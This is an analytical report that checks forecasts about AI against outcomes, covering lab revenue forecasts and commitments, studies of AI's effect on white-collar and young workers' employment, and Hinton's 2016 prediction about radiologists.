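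In October, OpenAI told investors that it expected a revenue run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and said customers hadn't increased their spending.

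| Measure | OpenAI's forecast | Result | Forecast ÷ result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13bn | Very roughly $11bn | About 1.2 |
| Run rate, end of November 2026 | About $62bn | $50bn | 1.25 |
| Run rate, end of December 2026 | At least $70bn | Open; $50bn a month earlier | 1.4 if nothing changes |

OpenAI's revenue would need to grow by 40% in December to meet the company's October forecast. The people who made that forecast had full access to the company's accounts and were looking less than three months ahead, yet their error will probably be larger than that of many full-year business forecasts. Labs' revenue forecasts have been both too high and too low, so a forecaster shouldn't automatically double a lab's projections.

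### The 421 forecasters who guessed too low

The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group seemed more likely than most to overestimate AI revenue.

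The median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual run rate was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was about 53% of the outcome.

Epoch AI considered three causes of the error. One is that some people may have forecast revenue for the whole year, which would be lower than the year-end run rate, but this probably explains little of the error. Of the 33 forecasters who gave reasons, nine clearly used the run rate, only two clearly used the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify. The survey had also given its starting figure as a run rate, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have forecast a run rate anyway.

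The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's run rate from August 2024. By December, the labs' combined run rate was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters also underestimated growth. Many of those who explained their answers assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, so Epoch AI attributed most of the error to underestimated growth.

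Measuring the error in proportional terms divides it more evenly between the old starting figure and the underestimated growth. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure the survey supplied. If forecasters had applied the same growth to $6.4 billion, they would have predicted about $22 billion. The old starting figure therefore accounts for nearly half of the error, and the underestimated growth for the rest. At least in a market growing this quickly, using data only four months old can add about as much error as misjudging future growth.

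The median forecast was about five months late, much like Anthropic's forecast for 2026. People who expected revenue to triple were wrong by a factor of almost two, but revenue would have reached the level they predicted by the following summer at the latest.

The same people predicted some results on tests of AI ability very accurately. They expected the best AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. So they did not consistently exaggerate or play down AI's effects. The revenue result also concerns only one outcome in one year. All 421 people were predicting the same number, so their shared error is closer to one piece of evidence than to 421.

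### How large is the application layer?

Some of the labs' revenue comes from other AI companies, which pay part of it with money from investors instead of customers. IDC describes circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Nvidia, for example, committed $30 billion to a funding round for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. IDC argues that application revenue is a cleaner signal because it comes from buyers who decide, usually each year, whether a product is worth its price.

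That argument is mostly right, but IDC goes too far in saying that business applications have no such problem. A start-up can pay for an AI coding tool with money from investors who also own shares in the tool's maker. The application layer is also harder to measure, and the two detailed estimates from 2026 differ widely.

| Source | Amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $77.3bn | September 2026 | Businesses' spending on AI applications, including the labs' own |
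| *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* | $21.2bn | May 2026 | AI sales that application companies disclosed, excluding the labs |

The larger estimate comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending. The estimate includes $34 billion for coding tools and $25 billion for chatbots. Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe the market is large.

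The smaller estimate includes $17.5 billion from AI products at established public software companies and $3.7 billion from private companies that specialise in AI. It is a fairly low minimum because it leaves out companies that don't disclose their AI sales, including those that add AI to an existing product without charging separately for it.

Much of the difference comes from which companies count as application companies. In Menlo's figures, the labs' own coding tools earned $24 billion. Menlo also gives $25 billion for chatbots and $9.5 billion for AI assistants from companies other than the labs. If the second figure is part of the first, the labs earned the other $15.5 billion. Subtracting the labs' $24 billion and $15.5 billion leaves about $38 billion for other companies, less than twice the independent estimate. Four more months of rapid growth and some undisclosed sales could explain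 the remaining difference.

Menlo's estimate of all business spending on using AI, $177 billion, is harder to accept as a year's total. Menlo says the leading labs received 69% of that, or about $122 billion. Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, and OpenAI must have earned less than $50 billion, because its run rate only approached that level at the end of the period. Google and other labs are unlikely to have earned the remaining $37 billion or more. The $177 billion makes more sense as a run rate, which would need adjusting before it could be compared with annual wages or GDP.

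Published estimates of the 2025 AI market ranged from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The highest came from the research firm Gartner, which counts the full price of any product with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to the total. To judge whether businesses are choosing to pay for AI, forecasters should use application-layer figures instead of totals like Gartner's.

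### What revenue can prove

Revenue proves that customers were willing to pay, which is stronger evidence of AI's value than a survey answer or a test score, especially when the customers buy again. It doesn't prove that they gained from the purchase. IDC's own survey found that few organisations report measurable financial results from AI, though many report that individual workers are more productive. Firms may be buying AI to experiment or to keep up with competitors, and they can do that for several years before deciding whether it was worthwhile.

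Spending on AI can also grow much faster than output, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. An estimate of that company's productivity based on its payments to Anthropic would have been badly wrong.

Revenue can also understate AI's impact. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Customers received more AI for each dollar, but this counts only as a reduction in revenue. If competition keeps pushing prices down, AI could have a large effect on the economy while earning the labs fairly little.

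Revenue also doesn't show that a company is profitable. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites The Information's reporting that OpenAI had revenue of roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter and an operating margin of about −122%, which means it spent about $2.20 for every dollar it earned. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion. Customers who pay less for a service than it costs to provide may stop buying it when the price rises.

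Rapid growth in AI revenue is very weak evidence that AI is displacing workers, with a likelihood ratio close to one. A law firm might buy an AI tool so that it can hire fewer junior staff, or so that its existing staff can take on more cases, and the tool's maker would record the same sale either way.

Menlo tried to separate these cases by asking where the money came from. It found that new budgets funded 55% of additional AI spending, and existing software or labour budgets funded the rest. So less than half of the new spending directly replaced wages, and perhaps much less, because the remaining 45% includes software. But AI can displace workers even when the money for it comes from a new budget. If a company creates an AI budget in January and leaves ten vacancies unfilled in June, the spending still counts as new, and only employment data can show the lost jobs.

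### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The quarterly increase also fell in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, close to the rate that surprised Epoch AI's forecasters in 2025.

The slowdown has several possible explanations, with different implications for the wider economy. Without the $600 million in price cuts, growth would have been about 52%, so the cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic has also said that it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, and it spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on expensive short-term computing, which it would be unlikely to do if customers were losing interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggested that OpenAI's models had become more competitive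 and that some customers disliked Anthropic's rules on retaining their data.

OpenAI's run rate grew by about 70% in the same quarter, which supports the idea that some customers switched or divided their spending, and makes a general fall in demand unlikely during those months. October and November are less clear, because OpenAI stopped growing and Anthropic left its run rate for the end of October blank in its filing. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts show a strong recovery, customers probably moved back. If they don't, the two largest labs will have slowed at once, which would be the first real evidence in this period that business demand was weakening.

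Forecasters who follow these figures closely have often revised their forecasts. FutureSearch's central forecast for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 was $93 billion in June, $140 billion in August, $112 billion in mid-October and $128 billion in mid-November. In November it gave a 10% chance of a run rate below $92 billion and a 10% chance of one above $188 billion. Such a wide range for a single company only six months ahead suggests that revenue data can settle little about 2030.

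### Commitments that future revenue must cover

As of its November filing, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure and much of it not due for many years. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

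At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take about thirteen years to bring in $895 billion in revenue. It has little freedom to withdraw from its contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70% of the value of seven contracts, worth $630 billion in total, is non-cancellable. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time.

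Anthropic can probably pay next year's bills whatever happens to sales. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. The later payments depend on growth. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent about 48% of its revenue on computing. For $70 billion to be the same share of next year's revenue, it would have to earn about $145 billion, roughly twice its third-quarter pace. (This is only a rough guide, because some of the money may buy equipment that lasts for years.)

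These contracts can be read as a revenue forecast that will cost Anthropic money if the forecast is wrong, which makes them better evidence of what the company believes than an interview is. They are weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since telecom companies in the 1990s also spent heavily because of forecasts that proved wrong.

By May 2026, five of the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion that year. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compared this with the $63.2 billion of AI revenue it could trace to regulatory filings or dollar figures given by executives, which was 9.2% of the planned investment. That comparison makes the investment look worse than it should, because the $63.2 billion leaves out revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet reported in public accounts, and because new data centres take 18–24 months to start earning revenue. Still, a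 broader revenue estimate of $123 billion is only 17.8% of the planned investment.

The author calculated that the narrower figure would have to roughly quadruple in 30 months, to about $250 billion, for the investment to pay off at normal profit margins. That requires growth of about 74% a year, far slower than the labs grew in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, but far faster than OpenAI grew in October and November.

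## White-collar jobs: forecasts of losses and the employment data

AI companies' revenue doesn't show whether their customers employ fewer people, so checking a forecast of job losses requires employment data. The best-known such forecast is Amodei's from May 2025. US unemployment has hardly changed since then. Employers do seem to be hiring fewer young people for the kind of work he described, but researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed to this.

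### What Amodei and Altman predicted

Axios paraphrased Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%, so the word "could" may be the reporters'. In a direct quotation, Amodei described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He expected that in "as little as a couple of years or less", companies would move from using AI to help workers to using it to do their work.

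His later statements, which Lichtenberg collected in July 2026, moved in both directions:

| Date | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment at 10–20%, in one to five years |
| January 2026 | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people |
| May 2026 | If AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive |
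| June 2026 | Large, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |

Only the first of these has numbers and a deadline, so it is still the one to check against outcomes. The May 2026 statement is compatible with large job losses, despite its reassuring tone. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays the same only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, seven in ten of the jobs disappear. Amodei was appealing to the Jevons paradox, whose original example is coal. More efficient steam engines made coal cheaper to use, and people burned more of it. Nobody knows whether demand for legal or accounting work would grow as strongly.

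Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also warned in June 2025 that entry-level jobs were at risk. In May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, according to *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now", and added that it still might. He was therefore admitting an error about timing, and he had never given a number that could be scored. He changed his mind partly because he had tried handing his own messages over to AI and gone back to answering them himself, which is weak evidence about the labour market.

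Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares when their chief executives softened their warnings, and predictions of mass unemployment could attract taxes and regulation. But critics had already dismissed the original warnings as hype for the companies' products. Either message could have a commercial motive, so motive doesn't help much in deciding which is right.

### How far behind the forecast is

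By November 2026, 18 of the 60 months in Amodei's forecast had passed, and the unemployment rate had fallen from 4.2% to 4.0%. That is well below where any steady rise from the start of the forecast would have put it, but the forecast could still come true by May 2030.

To reach 10% by the deadline, unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in 42 months, or about 0.14 points a month. In a labour force of about 170 million, that means roughly 10 million more unemployed people. Unemployment rose faster during the financial crisis of 2008–09, from 5% to 10% in about 18 months, but that took the worst recession in decades.

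Economists expect much slower change, even if AI improves very quickly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts to assume that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the experts' forecasts implied that AI would cost about 10 million jobs by 2050. Amodei's lower figure implies about the same number twenty years earlier. (The experts were forecasting how many people would leave the labour force, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.)

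### Unemployment in exposed occupations

If AI were already displacing many office workers, unemployment should have risen more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. McCrory found no such difference, as Lichtenberg reported in July 2026. McCrory based his definition of exposure on Claude usage. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) had set out a measure of this kind, which scores an occupation higher if AI could do its tasks, if people already use Claude for them at work, and if those people tend to hand over the whole task.

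The result doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's measure. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, ranked occupations with an exposure measure from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

These comparisons can miss some of the job losses Amodei forecasts, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the data, and one who waited tables in college and now can't find work as an analyst counts as an unemployed waiter. If AI kept people out of entry-level office jobs, some of the resulting unemployment would appear in the less exposed group.

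The Budget Lab at Yale University uses the same household survey to track the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share in vulnerable occupations should fall. The lab's first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It found a broadly stable labour market, as its co-authors described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The shares had changed about as fast as they did after 1984, when computers were spreading through offices, and after 1996, when the commercial internet was new, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, as reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

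The occupational mix also doesn't show changes within an occupation. If a company hires a 40-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old, the share of programmers stays the same.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied recent graduates as the group most likely to suffer. They examined June, July and August 2026 because recent graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and they thought this might be the first year with enough AI use at work to have an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same when they included people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployment.

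### Young workers in the payroll data

The main evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's records to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In their latest results, published in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, employment among people aged 22–25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers saw no widespread displacement across the economy.

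The 19% figure is the decline in young people's employment in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, not the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, which produces the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

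That growth may include some of the same people. Suppose 100 graduates were going to become analysts and another 100 care workers, but ten of the would-be analysts go into care work instead. There are now 90 analysts and 110 care workers, a gap of 18%, although nobody is unemployed. This is one way a large gap in the payroll data could coexist with flat unemployment in the household survey. The ten graduates may still be worse off, because they are in jobs they didn't want.

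The gap was 15% on the same measure in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Even if AI caused all of it, that would be less than the 50% Amodei forecast, so the trend would have to speed up a lot for his forecast to come true.

The earlier headline figures of 13% and 16% don't belong to the same series as the 19%. The researchers adjusted the 16% for firm-level shocks, such as a company cutting back on all recruitment, but not the 19%. In August 2026 they wrote that estimates with this adjustment still pointed in the same direction but had become more sensitive to the choice of method.

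A public dashboard now updates the main results every month. Its sample follows 25,000 firms over five years, and those firms had 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). Since then, young people's employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

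The dashboard also divides occupations by how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell, or grew less, in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks, but showed no clear pattern where they tend to work with the AI. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that difference, so the difference is one of the better reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the decline or slower growth.

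### Danish firms that use AI and firms that don't

An exposure measure shows which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had data on both for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared changes after November 2022 among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that had not.

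The study found no effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. It also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. The same method did show that chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupations, so noisy data are a less likely explanation for the lack of measured effects on earnings and hours.

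Early-career jobs declined in Denmark much as they did in the United States. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the share of early-career workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from a base of around 8%. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The data are consistent with an extra decline of at most a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which made up 43% of the total. That amounts to 0.14 points overall, so chatbot adoption could explain at most about a quarter of the decline.

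This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for young workers' problems, though it has weaknesses. At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used chatbots anyway. These workplaces were the comparison group, so any effect of AI would look smaller. The records also stop in December 2024, before most companies had agents that could complete long tasks alone. And employers might stop hiring juniors before they adopt AI, because they expect it to do that work later. For this reason, Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows both exposure to AI and firms' actual adoption.

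### Why the findings on young workers conflict

Part of the conflict comes from timing. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was launched. Two studies that SIEPR reviewed found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between the two events. Google economists were among those who blamed interest rates for the decline, according to Fortune (2026). Google sells AI, but the dates can be checked in public records.

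Many firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, especially in technology. Remote work is a third possible explanation, because it makes it harder for juniors to learn from colleagues and so less attractive for firms to hire them. All three explanations apply to the same occupations as AI does, because a job someone can do on a laptop at home is often one a language model can help with.

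Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations and found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they controlled for remote work and exposure to interest-rate rises. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, so the later decline is more than a correction of over-hiring. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

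But accounting for education shrinks the gap, which suggests that some of it reflects a bad job market for graduates in general. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

The two sides may each be partly right, but about different years. According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the decline among entry-level workers wasn't notable until 2024. Interest rates and over-hiring could therefore explain much of the decline in 2022 and 2023, when AI models were too limited to replace many junior workers, and AI could explain more of the decline since. This seems the most plausible reading, but no study has yet shown how much of the 19% is due to AI.

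The studies also disagree because they measure adoption differently, even when they compare firm with firm:

| How the researchers identify adopters | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers say their employer encourages chatbots (Denmark) | No difference in young workers' share of jobs |
| Job adverts mention generative AI skills (US) | Junior employment falls sharply compared with other firms |
| Firms spend money on business AI products (US) | Total employment grows by 10% in two years |

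A firm that advertises for people to build AI into its operations has probably adopted AI more extensively than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. AI may have had a measurable effect on jobs there, or the firm may have been reorganising and cutting junior posts anyway. Firms that spend heavily on AI may be growing firms that spend more on everything. None of the researchers could assign AI to firms at random, so each result partly reflects which firms chose to adopt it.

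### How many displaced workers the survey could miss

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the margin of error for a one-month change in the unemployment rate at about 0.2 percentage points, with 90% confidence. For a labour force of 170 million, that gives

0.2% × 170 million = 340,000 people

AI could therefore raise unemployment by more than 300,000 people in a month without anyone being able to tell the increase from sampling error.

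The number of people who lose their jobs could be larger still, because those who find new ones are no longer counted as unemployed. If 340,000 displaced workers are unemployed at any one time, and they take six months on average to find a new job, then 680,000 are displaced each year (340,000 ÷ 0.5). If they take three months on average, the number is almost 1.4 million. The unemployment figures also exclude anyone who retires or goes back to college instead of looking for work.

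Averaging over many months reduces sampling error, so a lasting rise of 0.2 points in unemployment would eventually become clear. Researchers would then have to show that AI caused the rise, which is difficult because ordinary economic changes often move unemployment by more than that.

The margin of error grows roughly with the square root of how many times smaller a group is than the whole labour force. For a group that makes up 4% of the labour force, the margin is about five times as large, or about one percentage point. For the difference between two groups that each contain a fifth of the labour force, it is about 0.6 points in a single month. Quarterly figures, which SIEPR used, have a smaller margin, but a real difference of a few tenths of a point between the most and least exposed workers could still go unnoticed.

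The difference in sample size helps to explain why ADP's payroll data show a gap that the household survey doesn't. ADP has millions of records, so researchers can divide workers by age and occupation and still have large groups. The household survey covers far fewer people but represents the whole country, while ADP's clients may not be typical. The gap could be a real effect on young workers that is too small for the survey to detect, or it could be peculiar to ADP's clients.

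The rise in unemployment that Amodei predicted would certainly show up in the survey, because ten million more unemployed people is about thirty times the one-month margin of error. A steady rise of 0.14 percentage points a month would be hard to detect in the first month but obvious within three or four. The stable figures up to November 2026 are therefore strong evidence that no such rise has begun, but much weaker evidence about what will happen by 2029.

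### Why reduced hiring shows up later than layoffs

A layoff leaves a record almost immediately, because the worker can claim unemployment benefit and the government publishes the number of new claims every week. If a firm decides not to advertise a job, nobody makes a claim, and the person who would have been hired may not know about the job.

Suppose a company has 1,000 analysts and 2% of them leave each month. If it lays off 200, employment falls by 20% at once. If it stops replacing anyone who leaves, the same fall takes about 11 months. If it replaces half of those who leave, it takes about 22 months. A company that began replacing only half when Amodei gave his interview would not have reached the 20% fall by November 2026.

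A drop in hiring is also harder to see than a rise in layoffs because employers hire far more people than they lay off. US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An extra 160,000 layoffs a month would therefore be a 10% increase, while 160,000 fewer hires would be a decrease of only 3%.

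Several sources suggest that AI's effect would appear first in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers came mainly from less hiring rather than more departures. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others.

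The same process may be happening in call centres. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment had fallen substantially among early-career customer service workers, while the number of older ones held steady or grew, according to SIEPR. Apollo's Torsten Slok has pointed out that total call-centre employment has been steady or rising, as Rogelberg reported. Both can be true if call centres keep experienced staff longer and hire fewer beginners, which they can do without laying anyone off.

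*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published in November, describes the largest estimate of missing jobs, which comes from two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers said the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", though they also mentioned interest rates and pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

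That estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year since 2019 even without AI, the shortfall would be more than a third smaller. The report also found that the entry-level share of job adverts was 3–8% below its recent average in industries with widespread AI use, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That comparison is better evidence about AI because it doesn't rely on extending an old trend.

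Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are less informative. Brookings warned that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI than in admitting to having hired too many people. Technology companies announced more than 115,000 layoffs in 2026 by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those citing AI, according to Rogelberg. The total averages about 23,000 a month, or 1.4% of all US layoffs at September's rate. In the Census Bureau's business survey, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses.

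### The position in November 2026

In early November, PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reported 165,000 new jobs in October and upward revisions for the two months before. But the next release showed a loss of 6,000 jobs. Layoffs were low. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record.

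In their outlook for 2027, which Lichtenberg reported on 16 November, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected another year of little hiring and little firing "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact". They based their argument on past recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards. Firms seem to keep people they could replace while business is good and let them go when it turns bad. Goldman didn't forecast a recession in 2027, so it expected the losses to come later.

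Lichtenberg also reported objections to this view. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that as AI takes over the core of a job, the checking and supervision around it grow. The political writer Richard Hanania sees no progress towards Amodei's 10–20% and says managers keep staff they don't strictly need for reasons that include loyalty and not wanting to feel like a bad person. Narayanan's objection is stronger because, if he is right, the work might not disappear at all. Hanania's reasons explain why managers keep people in good years, but many managers would have less room for such preferences in a recession, when Goldman expects the cuts.

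The bigger problem is that Goldman gave no year or number for what happens after 2027. Low layoffs now are about equally likely whether or not displacement is coming later, so they can't count for or against the forecast. The history of routine jobs is evidence that technology can remove work in steps, but those steps spanned four recessions and about forty years.

Goldman's estimate could also prove correct without unemployment rising as much as Amodei predicts. One of its economists, Joseph Briggs, estimated that AI might displace up to 9% of workers during the transition, or about 15 million people. If that took ten years and each person needed six months to find another job, about 750,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time. This would raise unemployment by roughly 0.4 percentage points, compared with the six points needed to reach Amodei's lower figure. If a recession concentrated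 most of the displacement in two years, the rise would be about two points, or a third of what is needed.

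## Radiologists and driverless cars: forecasts that came early

Amodei's forecast about office jobs still has years to run, but the deadlines for two older sets of AI forecasts have passed or nearly passed. One set was about radiologists, who interpret medical scans, and the other was about driverless cars. In both cases, the technology worked in demonstrations long before it changed much in hospitals or on roads.

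### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then working for both Google and the University of Toronto, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to *Is the Singularity Near?*, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. His longer estimate runs to the end of 2026.

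Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read the images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was a capability forecast in Hinton's own field, but the advice rested on an impact forecast, which depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals would respond.

Hinton later made a similar distinction, saying in May 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). A year later, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called his forecast "a bad prediction" and said he had been "way early". His idea of radiology came from a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still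 expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gave no new date, so nobody can score the revised forecast.

### Tools, jobs and pay up to 2026

The supply of AI tools grew about as quickly as an enthusiast in 2016 could have hoped. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted the products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised:

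| Period | New radiology authorisations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 15 | 15 |
| 2016–2019 | 118 | 133 |
| 2020–2022 | 347 | 480 |
| January 2023 to June 2026 | 750 | 1,230 |

The total overstates the number of tools that read scans. The FDA's full list includes about 400 entries for scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in, and a new version of an old product can get its own entry. Authorisation also doesn't show that radiologists use a tool. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice in 2024.

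The number of radiologists also grew. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports growth of about 10% over ten years, while the American College of Radiology (ACR) gives 17.3% for 2014–2023. The increase was small relative to population. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the US had 11.1 practising radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022, when they numbered 38,306.

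Pay and vacancies show the shortage more clearly. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Mousa's slightly older figure of $520,000 was 48% above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was nearer a tenth. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 open postings for radiologists, about one for every five in the country, and 1,470 of those postings had been open for more than 60 days.

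Hospitals ignored Hinton's advice. Training programmes offered 1,478 places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, although fewer people applied (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). Training takes five or six years, so if programmes had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the last ones would have qualified around 2021. The country would since have gone without about five classes of more than 1,000 people each. On top of today's vacancies, it would be missing over 5,000 radiologists, or roughly one in eight.

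### Why accurate reading didn't remove the job

In 2017, a year after Hinton spoke, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. On that one task, his capability forecast came true four years before its first deadline. Mousa explains why hospitals nevertheless kept their radiologists.

Most tools detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for an ordinary day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when a tool moves to a hospital with different patients and equipment. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

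A better model would solve some of these problems, but the hospital would still need permission to use it without a doctor. The FDA asks the maker of an assistive tool to show that the tool performs as well as a product already on sale, because a physician will read the scan anyway. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that the software will reject any scan it can't handle. Many malpractice insurance policies now exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, and diagnostic errors lead to about a third of US malpractice payouts.

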